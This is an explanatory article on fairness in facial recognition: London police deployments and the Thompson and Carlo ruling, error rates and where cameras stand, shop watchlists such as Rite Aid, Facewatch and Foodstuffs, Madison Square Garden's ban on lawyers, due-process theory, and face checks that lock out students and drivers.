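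Police stopped Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, near London Bridge in February 2024, under the Met's earlier rules. The software had matched him to his brother, who was wanted by a court for breaching bail after being accused of seriously injuring Thompson. Officers doubted that they had the right man but still questioned him, asked for his fingerprints and threatened to arrest him when he declined. Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group that supports him, says they held him for more than 20 minutes and checked him for scars and tattoos, although he had shown them several identity documents.

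An average error rate is a poor guide to Thompson's own risk of a false match, because he looks like his brother, who is on the watchlist, while most people look like nobody on it. The Met could store his face as an exception so that the software stopped confusing the two men, but that would put an innocent man's biometric data on a police database, which he told the court he objects to.

### Accuracy and the threshold

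Raising the threshold produces fewer false alerts but lets more wanted people walk past. The Met used a setting of 0.6 until June 2024, tried 0.62 for about two weeks in July, and has used 0.64 since.

In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the software on footage from real deployments. At a match threshold of 0.6, it wrongly matched about one face in 6,000 when the watchlist held 10,000 people, and about one in 60,000 when it held 1,000. False matches are more likely with a longer watchlist because each face is compared with more people. Lindsey Chiswick, the Met director responsible for the technology, told the court that the laboratory had found no statistically significant differences by race or gender in either false or correct matches.

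Oswald, Jorgensen and colleagues, who study policing technology, point out that the same tests did find racial bias at lower thresholds. As a hypothetical example of how this can happen, suppose the software gives slightly higher scores to pairs of strangers from one group than to pairs from another. At a low threshold, it might wrongly flag 40 in every 100,000 members of the first group and 10 in every 100,000 members of the second. At a high threshold, the figures might be 0.4 and 0.1. The absolute gap would almost disappear, but members of the first group would still be four times as likely to be wrongly flagged.

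At the low threshold, a test on 50,000 faces from each group would produce about 20 false alerts in one group and 5 in the other, which is enough to reveal the difference. At the high threshold, it would most likely produce none in either group. A finding of "no significant difference" can therefore mean that the groups face equal risks, or only that false alerts were too rare to reveal a difference.

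False alerts on the street are rare too. From January to early September 2024 there was one for every 33,435 faces, less than a fifth of the rate in the laboratory's test, although the watchlists were at least as long and the threshold was the same for most of the period. The judges did not explain the difference. Of all alerts in that period, 2.1 percent were false. BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that the system falsely flagged ten people in the year to September 2025. Big Brother Watch (2025) says the cameras scanned more than three million faces that year, which puts the rate below one in 300,000. The higher threshold probably explains much of the fall.

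Eight of those ten people were Black. This could mean that the software makes more mistakes with Black faces, or that the cameras stood where many Black people walk. If 40 percent of the people scanned were Black and the software treated everyone equally, the chance of eight or more Black people among ten false alerts would be about 1 in 80. If 60 percent were Black, it would be about 1 in 6. Another possible explanation is that Black people are overrepresented on the watchlist, in which case a Black passer-by is likely to be compared with more faces resembling their own.

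The Met's privacy safeguards make it harder to choose between these explanations. The software deletes unmatched faces immediately, so there is no record of how many Black people it scanned. Observers standing near the camera could estimate the proportion without storing anyone's face. Oswald and colleagues add that because the watchlists are also deleted, nobody can independently assess how officers compiled them or whether the cameras missed anyone on them. The miss rate is therefore as hard to establish here as at the airport checkpoint.

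### Where the cameras stand

Even if the software had the same error rate for every group, most of its errors could still affect one group. If group A made up 20 percent of a city's residents but 60 percent of the people who passed the cameras, it would experience about 60 percent of the errors.

| | Group A | Everyone else |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Residents | 200,000 | 800,000 |
| Faces scanned | 600,000 | 400,000 |
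| False alarm rate | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Mistaken stops, if officers act on every alert | 6 | 4 |
| Mistaken stops per million residents | 30 | 5 |
| Scans per resident | 3 | 0.5 |

Group A bears 60 percent of the mistaken stops, three times its share of the population. A member of group A is six times as likely as anyone else to be stopped by mistake. The reason is that

mistaken stops per resident = scans per resident × false alarm rate

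and a test for equal error rates checks only the last term. Better software would reduce the number of mistaken stops, but members of group A would still be scanned six times as often, and the watchlisted people among them would be more likely to be caught than watchlisted people elsewhere.

An engineer could equalise mistaken stops per resident by cutting the false alarm rate for group A to a sixth of everyone else's. The software would then have to apply a stricter threshold to group A, and anyone who cares about equal process would object to two people on the same pavement facing different rules. The software would also have to classify every passer-by by group. Moving some of the cameras instead would avoid both problems.

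The police can reply that cameras belong where the crime is. People in those places are more likely to be victims, so group A may also get most of the benefit. This is a good answer to a complaint about group shares, although the person wrongly stopped may not be the person the cameras protect. The reply also depends on how well recorded crime reflects actual crime. Police find many drug offences by searching people, for example, so the figures partly reflect where officers have already searched.

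The Met ranks hexagons within each command unit, not across London, so even the safest unit has hotspots and the cameras are spread more widely. But officers also have to weigh how much privacy people expect in a place, and the policy says this will typically be lower on a busy central street than in a "quiet suburban park or backstreet", so people who can afford to live somewhere quiet may get more protection.

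### The police case

In the year to September 2025, officers made 962 arrests after using live facial recognition, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). More than a quarter were of people involved in violence against women and girls, including suspects in rape and strangulation cases. Biometric Update's *Metropolitan Police to expand live facial recognition use even amid legal challenge* reports that 549 of those arrested were wanted by the courts, so many of the arrests enforced existing court orders. Since the Met began using the cameras, more than 1,000 of the people arrested have been charged or cautioned.

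Defenders can also appeal to equal process, because the software applies the same threshold to everyone who passes. An officer looking for suspects from memory may stop people on a hunch, which can be prejudiced. A scan takes none of an innocent person's time, and the software deletes their face data immediately. Frederick Schauer's argument for treating all airline passengers alike is strongest for light searches, and it is hard to think of a lighter search than a face scan. The Met also announces most deployments in advance and puts up signs.

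A false alert does not have to lead to a stop. Of the ten people the system falsely flagged, officers did not stop four, and they arrested none of the ten. Nearly all alerts point to the right person, so officers have good reason to take them seriously. But that makes things worse for the rare person the software misidentifies, because an officer who has seen fifty correct alerts in a row may be slow to believe that the next is a mistake.

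The strongest recent evidence for the cameras comes from Croydon, in south London, where the Met tested cameras fixed to lampposts and other street structures from October 2025 to March 2026. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that more than 470,000 people passed them and police made 173 arrests. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) reports that the Met recorded 10.5 percent less crime in the area than a year earlier, and 21 percent fewer offences linked to violence against women and girls.

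The arrests are easier to attribute to the cameras than the fall in crime is. Crime may have fallen elsewhere in London too, some of it may have moved a few streets away, and the extra officers who came with the cameras may themselves have deterred people. A trial on London's railways went much worse. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reports that rail police spent £320,000 scanning more than 500,000 faces, which produced one false match and no arrests directly from the technology. The public benefit of scanning can evidently vary a great deal between deployments.

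### The case against scanning everyone

Collings (2026) argues in *EFF and Civil Society Groups Call on Nottinghamshire Police*, a protest against another force's plans, that live facial recognition treats everyone as a suspect by default. According to the Commission's figures for London, the cameras scanned about 1.7 million faces in 130 deployments, or roughly 13,000 each time, and correctly identified about nine people per deployment. Gary Marx's objection to testing every employee for drugs applies here to thousands of people at a time.

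Someone who dislikes being scanned has few ways to avoid it. A traveller can decide not to fly, but people have to use the streets. Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, told the court that she had stayed away from a demonstration at the King's Coronation and avoids the Notting Hill Carnival because of the cameras. She also said she had seen officers stop people for covering their faces, which one officer admitted was legal but called suspicious. The judges excluded that statement as irrelevant to the legal question, so nobody tested it in court. If it is accurate, someone who tries to avoid the automatic check may be stopped by an officer instead.

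Counting only false alerts also leaves out some unwelcome stops. Big Brother Watch says most of the people the system flagged in the year to September 2025 were not wanted for arrest. The Home Office reports that police used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders at the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival and arrested seven for breaching their orders or notification requirements. The other 79 had been correctly identified, so their stops would not appear in any count of errors. Many people would still think it reasonable to check on registered sex offenders in a large crowd.

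Critics worry most about what permanent cameras could become. Big Brother Watch warns of cameras acting as "identity checkpoints on every street corner". Once a camera is on a lamppost, the police can use it to look for different people by changing the watchlist, and the limits on that list are largely set by a policy that the Met wrote and can rewrite. Before September 2024, according to Big Brother Watch, that policy let officers add associates of people already on a watchlist. Iris Marion Young would call this a question of domination, because the people who walk past have no part in deciding who is on the watchlist. The police can answer that Parliament should therefore set the limits, and that the same is true of most police powers.

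### Bridges and the limits on discretion

In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled for Ed Bridges, who had challenged South Wales Police over their use of live facial recognition. The judges found that the force's rules left too much to individual officers. The watchlist could include anyone "where intelligence is required", which could mean almost anybody, and the force had no criteria for where the cameras could go. Both faults concern procedural fairness, because if officers can list anyone and place cameras anywhere, the public has no rule to check their decisions against.

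The court also found that the force had failed in its public sector equality duty, the legal obligation on public bodies to consider how their actions affect different groups, because it had never properly checked whether the software was biased by race or sex. The judges did not find that the software was biased. The law in effect required the force to investigate a question of distributive fairness without requiring a particular answer.

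Bridges was not on the watchlist and officers did not stop him, and the judges considered the effect on his privacy negligible. They rejected his argument that this effect carries more weight because many other people experience it too, calling the question a matter of judgment, not multiplication. That conclusion matters for any system that scans crowds, but the Met's current policy does take numbers into account, treating a deployment as harder to justify the more people's rights it affects. The court's reasoning also fits a visitor better than someone who lives beside a permanent camera, because the effects of repeated scans on one resident add up without any need to combine different people's complaints.

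### What the High Court decided in Thompson and Carlo

Thompson and Carlo sued the Met in May 2024. The force then reviewed its policy, replaced it that September, and paid Thompson a settlement. In return, he and Carlo dropped their claims about the old policy, so no court has decided whether officers treated him lawfully at London Bridge. The case he and Carlo lost on 21 April 2026 was about the new policy, which did not exist when officers stopped him.

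The judges had to decide only whether the new policy was clear enough for people to foresee how it might affect them, and whether it prevented the officers applying it from setting its scope at will. Any measure that interferes with human rights must meet both requirements. The judges held that the policy did, because its rules on why and where the police may use the cameras, and whom they may look for, work together, and because an authorising officer must find each deployment proportionate. They accepted that "operational experience" means the organisation's knowledge of policing London, not one officer's hunch.

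The claimants argued that the police could set up cameras almost anywhere busy. Their expert, Martin Utley, estimated that 85 percent of the Met's area was in a crime hotspot or close enough to count as an access route. He later got 62 percent when he counted only roads and paths. The Met's own figure was 7.6 percent, but it seems to have divided the usable public space in hotspots by the whole area of London, including back gardens and the river, so the figures conflict less than they appear to. The judges thought the dispute irrelevant because the size of the area a rule covers does not determine whether the rule is clear. That is correct, but it does not address whether the police should scan so much of the city.

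Three of the five kinds of people on a hotspot watchlist can be included without any connection to the area. The judges said that adding them does not increase the intrusion on innocent people, because the cameras would scan the same crowd anyway. This reasoning is doubtful. The scanning would be the same, but in the laboratory results the judges had quoted earlier, a list ten times as long produced ten times as many false matches.

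The judges accepted that the policy could be unlawful if its effect was to discriminate against a section of the community. But the claimants' barrister had "no more than faintly asserted" the risk of racial discrimination, and had not relied on the equality duty. Although the Met had published its ten false alerts three months before the hearing, the judges gave no breakdown of errors by ethnicity. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, calls this a missed opportunity, and notes that the policy says only that officers "should consider" the effect of a deployment on particular groups. The law firm CMS, in *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy*, reads the judgment as suggesting that a discrimination claim with proper evidence might succeed. The claimant would need figures on who gets scanned and where, which the police are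 best placed to collect.

The court also did not decide whether using the cameras is necessary, whether officers follow the policy in practice, or how it would apply to permanent cameras. The judges accepted that officers may have used the same watchlist at two different places, which would be hard to reconcile with the promise to build each list for its location, but the claimants had not pleaded the point. Mark Rowley, the head of the Met, called the ruling a "significant and important victory for public safety" in the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*. Thompson has said he intends to appeal, and Big Brother Watch has been raising money for the appeal.

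### The government's plans of November 2026

On 4 November 2026 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, announced that a dedicated law would replace what it called a patchwork of existing rules. According to its *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), a new independent body will take over and expand the work of existing watchdogs. The main safeguards serve different ideas of fairness.

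| Planned safeguard | Idea of fairness it serves | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent tests for bias by age, gender and race | Distributive fairness, through equal error rates | Where the cameras stand |
| A law requiring use to be intelligence-led and proportionate | Procedural fairness (a reason for each deployment) and respect for people under no suspicion | How likely it must be that a wanted person is there |
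| A legal code of practice for all forces | Equal process, since the same rules would apply in every area | Whether officers follow the code on the street |
| A watchdog that can seek a court injunction against a force | Procedural fairness (independent correction) | Redress for a person stopped by mistake |

The government also plans a separate code for shops and other businesses that keep their own watchlists.

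The requirement for intelligence could limit where cameras go, depending on how it is worded. The Home Office says police will use the technology only when officers believe that wanted people "could be present in an area". With 15,000 people on the list, officers could believe this of almost any busy street. In 2019, Bridges's lawyer argued for a stricter condition, under which police would need reasonable suspicion, or see a real probability, that the people they wanted might be there. This rule would be more likely to keep cameras away from places where the police's only reason for using them was a high crime rate.

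Empathy had some influence on how the government drew up its plans. Officials surveyed 3,920 adults and held separate discussions with under-represented groups, which gives people like Thompson a better chance of being heard than a test of the software would. But none of the announced safeguards covers how officers should treat someone who says the machine is wrong. The law could require officers to explain why they stopped the person, and to end the stop as soon as reliable documents show a mistake. Those two rules might have helped Thompson more than a further drop in the error rate.

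Facial recognition cameras are spreading faster than the safeguards. The government has paid £11 million to triple the number of facial recognition vans available to police in England and Wales, and the Oxford Street cameras are due to start before the new law exists. Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion* (2026) quotes critics who accuse the police of "rushing ahead" without regulation. In the Met's favour, a court has just found its policy lawful, but the court declined to speculate about permanent cameras.

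## Shop watchlists and customers banned by face

Shops that use facial recognition keep their own watchlists, and shop staff usually decide who goes on them. A customer recognised by the system can lose access to a supermarket or pharmacy because of an accusation that nobody outside the business has examined. In the United States, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used such a system from about 2012 to 2020. Foodstuffs North Island, a New Zealand grocery co-operative, tested one in 25 supermarkets between February and September 2024. In Britain, the company Facewatch runs a shared watchlist for chains including Sainsbury's, Home Bargains and B&M.

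When a government takes something important from a person, lawyers commonly expect officials to give notice and reasons, rely on evidence the person can answer, let an impartial decision-maker hear the person's side, and allow an appeal. American constitutional law imposes such duties on governments but not on most shops. A shop could still meet them, roughly as follows.

| Stage | What a fair procedure would require |
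| --- | --- |
| Listing | Evidence such as video, checked by someone other than the accuser, and notice to the person if the shop can reach them |
| Match | A careful comparison of the two faces by a trained employee, and a record of the result |
| Approach | Telling the customer that a camera matched their face and what the shop thinks they did, then listening to the reply |
| Expulsion | A stated reason, the length of the ban, and written details of how to challenge it |
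| Complaint | Access to the entry and the evidence, a decision by someone with no stake in it, and an appeal outside the company |

### Getting onto the list

In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, took Rite Aid to court. The FTC alleged that employees had uploaded pictures of suspected shoplifters, including phone photographs and low-quality video stills, and that the company told store security to "push for as many enrollments as possible". Employees under pressure to add faces are poor judges of whether an accusation is sound. The watchlist grew to tens of thousands of people. Rite Aid did not tell customers about the system and instructed employees to keep it secret.

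No court tested these allegations. Under the US District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), Rite Aid settled without admitting or denying them. Alder, the editor of The HIPAA Journal, reports that the company "fundamentally" disagreed with the allegations about facial recognition and described its use of the technology as a pilot in a limited number of stores. The FTC said the technology was used in hundreds of stores.

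SmarterArticles' *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026) draws on a 2022 complaint to the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, to describe Facewatch's watchlist. Shop staff upload a photograph and a short account of what they think happened. They need a reasonable suspicion, but no police report, charge or conviction. Facewatch then shares the entry with subscribing businesses nearby, which according to the complaint meant within eight miles in London and 46 in very rural areas. Fortune (2022) reported that Big Brother Watch, which made the complaint, objected to "secret watch-lists with no due process". The regulator told Facewatch in 2022 that it had broken data protection law in eight respects, but closed the case in 2023 without a penalty after the company made changes.

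In April 2025, staff at a B&M in Cardiff wrongly told Byron Long, 66, that he had stolen £75 worth of goods on an earlier visit. On that visit he had bought a £7 packet of cat treats, and the shop's own video showed him paying for it. A colleague who watched the video before anyone accused him would have found the mistake, but a more accurate camera would only have made B&M more likely to stop him.

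Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment Report* (2026) sets out stricter rules. Two trained employees must confirm that a person qualifies for the list, for example by having been violent or abusive, stolen high-value items, or actively helped someone who did. They may not list children or disabled people. Accomplices stay on the list for three months and offenders for up to two years, and stores do not share their lists with each other. The rules include no step for telling people they have been listed, though some will know they are unwelcome because the store has given them a trespass notice, a formal ban.

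### From an alert to the wrong person

Rite Aid's matching seems to have been very poor. The FTC said the system produced more than 900 alerts for a single picture in one five-day period, in over 130 stores from New York to Seattle, more than anyone could have visited in that time. A simple log of past alerts would have revealed the problem, but Rite Aid did not track false matches. Its first supplier had expressly declined to promise that the product was accurate. The FTC also said false matches were more likely in stores in mostly Black and Asian areas than in mostly white ones. Police systems are tested for the same kind of gap.

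In the New Zealand trial, the cameras made 225,972,004 face scans, many of them of the same people, and raised 1,742 alerts. Staff confirmed 1,208 of these as matches, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner, the country's privacy regulator, which ran an inquiry alongside the trial. The staff check screened out the other 534 alerts, nearly a third of the total. The regulator concluded in June 2025 that the trial was lawful because its safeguards reduced a high level of intrusion to an acceptable one. The safeguards included having two trained employees check every alert and immediately deleting faces that did not match.

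RNZ's *Privacy commissioner inquiry finds supermarket facial recognition tech's use is justified* (2025) reports that staff nevertheless approached nine misidentified people and asked two of them to leave. That is one mistake for every 25 million scans, but most scans lead to nothing. Consumer NZ, a consumer group, argued that the mistakes should be compared with the number of people staff approached, which was about half the number of alerts. On that basis, about one in every 97 approaches would be a mistake. This figure is more relevant to an employee deciding whether to confront someone, much as the share of false alarms was more relevant to the airport officer.

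The figure of nine may be too low. Mary Sagen, in *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, quotes the inquiry's full report, which found up to 13 cases in which the checking process failed. In another 104, the store's notes were unclear about whether the person matched, whether staff approached them, or both. Sagen counts all 117 as failures, which goes too far because an unclear note may describe a correct match, although the stores cannot show that it does. Sagen also quotes the evaluator's view that facial recognition most likely increases the chance of a false approach, because it leads staff to approach more people.

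British firms have mostly blamed their employees when customers are wrongly stopped. In early 2026, staff at a Sainsbury's in south London looked back and forth between a phone and Warren Rajah's face, then took his shopping and told him to leave, although the system had recognised somebody else. According to *Sainsbury's ejects man misidentified as offender*, the company called this human error and said Facewatch's technology had never wrongly identified anyone in its shops. In August, employees at another London branch stopped Matt Arnold, a comedy promoter, although he had scanned his purchases and his loyalty card. *UK supermarket pauses facial recognition system after customer wrongly accused* (Retail Customer Experience, 2026) reports that Sainsbury's said staff had mishandled a valid alert, and that it suspended the system at that branch.

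If these explanations are correct, better software would not have helped either man. But Sainsbury's also decided who would receive the alert, how they would be trained and what they would do next. A firm that blames its staff counts only the software as the system, which is the narrowest answer to Mulligan and colleagues' question about what the system includes. Carroll (2026) reports in *Shoppers Falsely Accused of Stealing by Stores Using AI Facial Recognition Tech* that Facewatch advertises 99.98 percent accuracy and sent over 50,000 alerts in one month. These figures imply about ten false alerts a month. That estimate would not include Rajah, because the alert was about another man, or anyone the camera recognised correctly but the shop had wrongly accused.

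### Told to leave

Most people on Rite Aid's list were marked "Approach and Identify". Despite the wording, employees were supposed to ask them to leave and call the police if they refused. The FTC said staff also searched innocent customers, accused them of theft in front of their children, and sent people away without their medicines.

A short conversation would often reveal a mistake. TechRadar's *‘Shaking from head to toe’* describes how staff at a Budgens shop told a woman to leave because, they said, she had stolen "loads of meat" the week before. She and her husband had not been there for months. In the New Zealand trial, Te Ani Solomon was shopping with her teenage son on her 47th birthday when two employees wrongly told her she had been banned. The NZ Herald reports that the supermarket called it "a genuine case of human error". She later took a discrimination claim to the country's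 Human Rights Review Tribunal.

Shop workers also have a strong interest in how these encounters go. Foodstuffs recorded 7,257 assaults, threats, robberies and similar incidents in its stores in 2025, and a shop can't reasonably expect an employee to debate evidence with someone who punched a colleague last month. American courts allow a government to act first in an emergency and hold the hearing soon afterwards. A shop could likewise remove people it lists for violence and hear their side soon afterwards, while letting suspected shoplifters reply before it expels them. In either case, staff can speak quietly and say what the accusation is.

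### Trying to complain

Eastern Eye reports that Rajah had to send Facewatch a photograph and a copy of his passport to learn that he was not on its database. The shop had expelled him, but he had to give his personal data to a separate company he knew nothing about. Facewatch's records wrongly linked Ian Clayton, a retired health and safety professional, to a theft at a Home Bargains in Chester. When he rang the number on the shop's poster, he heard a recording with instructions to send an email. He learned what he was accused of only by making a formal request for his data. He told the Guardian that he felt "guilty until proven innocent". Home Bargains offered him a £100 voucher on condition that he kept the details confidential, but he refused.

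Foodstuffs lets people ask whether they are on a store's list and request removal. A removal request should give the date and time of the incident and explain what happened. An offender can provide these details, but someone the store has mistaken for an offender was not there and cannot provide them unless she first obtains her record. Employees of the store that listed her then decide the request, and may remove her only "in limited circumstances". Head office audits the process and the store must record its reasons, but this still falls well short of an impartial hearing. If the store refuses, she can complain to the Privacy Commissioner.

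The FTC's settlement went further on notice. It banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its shops for five years. If the company used such a system afterwards, it would have to write to each person it listed or acted against, investigate complaints and answer them in writing. The FTC's *Decision and Order* also required Rite Aid to assess the risk of "stigma, or severe emotional distress", so the harms it had to consider went beyond lost money. The company would still have judged complaints against itself. It never had to apply these rules to facial recognition, because its last shops closed in October 2025, with more than three years of the ban left (Bacon, 2025, *Rite Aid closes all remaining stores after 63 years in business*).

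Correcting a mistake may soon matter more in Britain. Stan (2026), in *Facewatch will alert UK police in seconds when you're flagged*, reported plans to notify officers about four seconds after a match. SmarterArticles says these alerts are for the most serious entries, and that in October Facewatch began testing a related service that sends case files to unnamed police forces. A British company normally has a month to answer a request for personal data, so an innocent person could face a police officer weeks before seeing the accusation.

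### Two reasons for a hearing

The more familiar reason for hearing people's side is that it prevents mistakes. The US Supreme Court adopted a test based on this reason in 1976, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a case about ending a man's disability benefits. Courts weigh how much the person stands to lose, how likely a mistake is, how much an extra safeguard would reduce that likelihood, and what the safeguard would cost the government. On this view, a hearing is a means of getting the right answer, so it is worth having only if it prevents enough harm to justify the expense.

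The cost of preventing each mistake depends heavily on the error rate. Suppose a chain approaches 50,000 flagged customers a month, and a one-minute conversation with each would reveal every mistake and cost 25 pence in staff time. The conversations would cost £12,500 a month. If ten approaches were mistaken, that would be £1,250 for each mistake prevented. If one in 97 were mistaken, as in the New Zealand estimate, it would be about £24. A company that trusts its 99.98 percent figure will therefore see little point in listening to customers, even if most of its mistakes happen at stages the figure does not cover.

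The same kind of reasoning can justify the cameras. Foodstuffs' evaluator estimated that the trial cut serious harm by 16 percent and prevented about 115 serious incidents, or nearly 13 for each of the nine people whom staff confronted by mistake. That estimate is uncertain because some of the supermarkets chosen for comparison stopped reporting regularly. Even if it is correct, it does not determine how staff should have treated those nine people.

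The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw objected in the 1970s that the Supreme Court's test overlooked the value of taking part in a decision about oneself. In the 1980s he developed what he called a dignitary theory of due process, which holds that a procedure matters partly because of how it treats the person going through it, whatever the result. If an institution judges someone without explaining why or letting her respond, she has reason to feel that it regards her as an object to be processed. Rajah made a similar complaint when he asked, according to Newswav, how anyone could be excluded from a place "and not have an understanding or an explanation".

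The difference between the two reasons is clearer when the customer is guilty. Suppose a man stole a bottle of whisky, the video proves it, and the camera recognises him correctly, so a hearing would not prevent a mistake about what he did. On Mashaw's theory he is still owed an explanation and a chance to reply, perhaps to say that he has since paid for the bottle or to ask how long the ban will last. The shop does not have to agree with him. This connects the dignitary theory to recognition respect, which is also owed to people who have stolen.

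The theory's weakness is that it gives little guidance about how much procedure dignity requires. It cannot plausibly require a tribunal for every stolen bottle. A hearing can also be an insult if a manager listens politely to a customer whom the company has already decided to ban. To avoid this, the manager would need the power to change the decision, and then the dignitary and instrumental reasons recommend much the same arrangements. They differ mainly when mistakes are rare, which weakens only the instrumental case.

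### Technological due process

In 2008 the legal scholar Danielle Citron argued that automated systems had undermined two protections in American law. Government agencies traditionally had to consult the public when making a general rule, and to provide notice and a hearing when applying it to one person. Citron was writing about agency software that cut off welfare benefits, identified parents who supposedly owed child support, and matched travellers' names with a no-fly list. This software combined the two steps without either protection. Programmers could change a policy while translating it into code, and the person affected might receive no usable explanation of the decision against her.

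Citron called her remedy "technological due process". She proposed that systems keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind each decision, so that agencies could give meaningful notice. Officials who hear appeals would learn about automation bias, the tendency to trust computers too readily, and would have to explain in detail why they relied on a computer's answer. Agencies would also test their software regularly and let the public examine and comment on the rules built into it.

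A match threshold of 90 or 93 percent is a general rule about how many innocent people staff will be prompted to confront, though customers may see it as a technical setting. The 104 unclear notes in New Zealand are a failure of the audit trail that harms both customers and the company, since neither can prove what happened. Foodstuffs now keeps a record of each alert for three years but deletes the camera image at midnight. This protects the privacy of the person pictured, but it also removes the best evidence that staff stopped the wrong person, unless the shop's ordinary security video still shows the incident. A shop could solve this by keeping the image for a few weeks whenever a customer disputes a match.

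### The lawyers at Madison Square Garden

A company can recognise the right person, explain its reasons and still provoke a serious complaint. In 2022 the owner of Madison Square Garden, a large arena in New York, began barring lawyers from its venues if their firms were suing it. The ban covered everyone at a firm, including those with no part in the case, and lasted until the litigation ended. New York's attorney general said it affected about 90 firms.

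The company used facial recognition to enforce the ban. That November, guards at Radio City Music Hall stopped Kelly Conlon, a New Jersey lawyer who had come to see the Christmas show with her daughter's Girl Scout troop. Her firm was suing a restaurant the company owned, but she was not working on the case. She waited outside while the girls watched the show.

On procedure alone, the company did rather better than many supermarkets. It had written to the firms, and the guards told Conlon why they were turning her away. They had also identified her correctly, so equal error rates would not have helped her. The company applied the same rule to every lawyer at every firm on the list, which satisfies a simple test of equal process. She could complain that nobody impartial had reviewed the ban, but she mainly objected to the rule itself and to the company's power to impose it.

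Facial recognition greatly increased that power. A guard cannot memorise thousands of lawyers' faces, so without the cameras the company could hardly have enforced its rule against lawyers who bought tickets like anyone else. The technology also makes it easy to exclude people for other reasons. In 2025 the company turned away a graphic designer because he had designed a T-shirt criticising its chief executive.

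### Domination and relational equality

Political philosophers in the republican tradition would describe Conlon's complaint as one about domination. Huynh-Watkins and Newell (2024), in *Abstracting Injustice*, apply this idea to police facial recognition, following the philosopher Philip Pettit. One party dominates another when it has the power to interfere in the other's choices and the other does not control that power. Pettit's standard example is a slave whose kindly master never interferes with him. The slave is still unfree because he depends on the master's continuing goodwill.

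On this view, the ban affects more people than those the guards turn away. A New York lawyer whose firm has never sued the company can attend concerts only as long as her firm does not take on a client with a claim against it. She may advise her colleagues against taking such a case, and someone injured at the arena may then find it harder to get a lawyer. A count of wrongful expulsions would not include these effects. Huynh-Watkins and Newell use Pettit's word "antipower" for the ability to resist such interference, for example through rights to inspect and challenge a system. They add that inspection alone is not enough, which fits this case, because Conlon knew how the system worked and still could not get in.

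Republicans can treat domination as a matter of degree, depending on how much the choice matters and whether there are good alternatives. This lets them answer the objection that if every café that can refuse a customer is dominating them, the word covers nearly all of commercial life and is too broad to be useful. A banned lawyer can hear music elsewhere but can't watch the Knicks play a home game. Sagen points out that two companies dominate New Zealand's grocery market, so many towns offer no real choice of supermarket. By this measure, a shared watchlist covering most of the food shops in a rural district could be worse than the ban on lawyers, even though preventing theft is a much better reason to exclude someone than punishing a lawsuit.

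Relational equality is the view that equality means people standing as equals, with none dominated or demeaned, rather than having equal shares. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson defended it in an influential 1999 article criticising theories that treat justice mainly as compensation for undeserved bad luck. She argued that egalitarians should aim to end oppressive social relationships and create a society in which people recognise a duty to justify their actions to one another on terms that others can accept. Although Conlon may have had more than her fair share of money and entertainment, Anderson's account still explains her complaint, because the company used its control of a concert hall to penalise people for taking it to court, where both sides are supposed to meet as equals.

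Anderson's idea is broader than Pettit's. A supermarket might ban shoplifters only after a fair hearing, with a right of appeal to an independent tribunal, and then display their photographs above the entrance. The tribunal controls the power to ban, which limits domination, but the display still marks the shoplifters as inferior to other customers. Anderson would object to the display even if the shop showed every shoplifter's face for the same length of time.

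### The owner's reply and the courts

The company said it had a legitimate reason for the ban, because lawyers in a dispute might use a visit to gather evidence or question employees outside the proper legal process. It could also say that the ban was temporary, and that an owner may choose its guests as long as it does not discriminate on grounds such as race. This last point has some merit, since an owner who had to admit everybody would in turn be subject to other people's will, and few people would want a small club to have to explain itself to a tribunal each time it turned someone away.

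The concern about evidence might justify excluding the lawyers working on a case, but it hardly applies to a colleague at a Christmas show with a group of children. The comparison with a private host is also weak, because the company sells tickets to the public and runs some of the best-known venues in the country. In 1916 New York's highest court let a theatre company exclude the critic Alexander Woollcott, whose reviews the company disliked. But in 1941 the legislature made it unlawful for theatres and concert halls, though not sports venues, to turn away most well-behaved adults with valid tickets.

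A group of banned lawyers relied on that statute. In November 2022 a judge ordered the company to admit them to concerts and shows if they had valid tickets, but allowed it to refuse to sell them tickets. An appeals court lifted the order in March 2023, ruling that the statute provides for a money penalty, not an injunction. The penalty is at most $500 per refusal, which a company of that size can easily treat as an operating expense.

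Other customers sued under a New York City law that forbids businesses to sell biometric data or otherwise profit from exchanging it. A federal judge dismissed their case in May 2024 because using face data to keep lawyers out was not the kind of transaction the law covers. If the 1941 statute had allowed courts to order admission, Conlon could have attended the Christmas show but not a basketball game. The statute would not have helped Rajah either, because a shopper holds no ticket.

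## Face checks that lock out students and drivers

An identity check compares a person's face with their own record, whereas police and shops use facial recognition to search a crowd for people on a watchlist. Identity checks typically harm honest users by failing to recognise them. Universities used face checks for exams taken at home during the Covid-19 pandemic, and Uber uses them for its drivers and couriers. After a failed check, a student can lose exam time or a courier can lose a day's pay.

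### How a check fails

The user takes a selfie or looks into a webcam, and the software must first find a face in the picture, a step called face detection. It may then test whether the camera is filming a live person or a photograph. It then compares the face with the stored picture and accepts the user if the similarity score is high enough.

| Step | How an honest user can fail | What happens to her |
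| --- | --- | --- |
| Camera and lighting | A dim room, glare on her glasses or a cheap webcam spoils the picture | She has to move, find a lamp or take off her glasses |
| Face detection | The software finds no face | She cannot go on to the next step |
| Comparison | Her selfie scores too low against an old or poor profile picture | The system treats her as somebody else |
| Retry | She has the same room, camera and face as before | She loses more time |
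| Lockout | She fails too often, or a reviewer agrees with the machine | She loses access to the exam or to work |

Proctorio, which makes exam-monitoring software, accepts in its *Response to RTL Nieuws* that face detection depends on lighting, and says this is true for every skin colour. But dark skin reflects less light, so a dim room can hide a dark-skinned student's features while a lighter-skinned student's remain visible.

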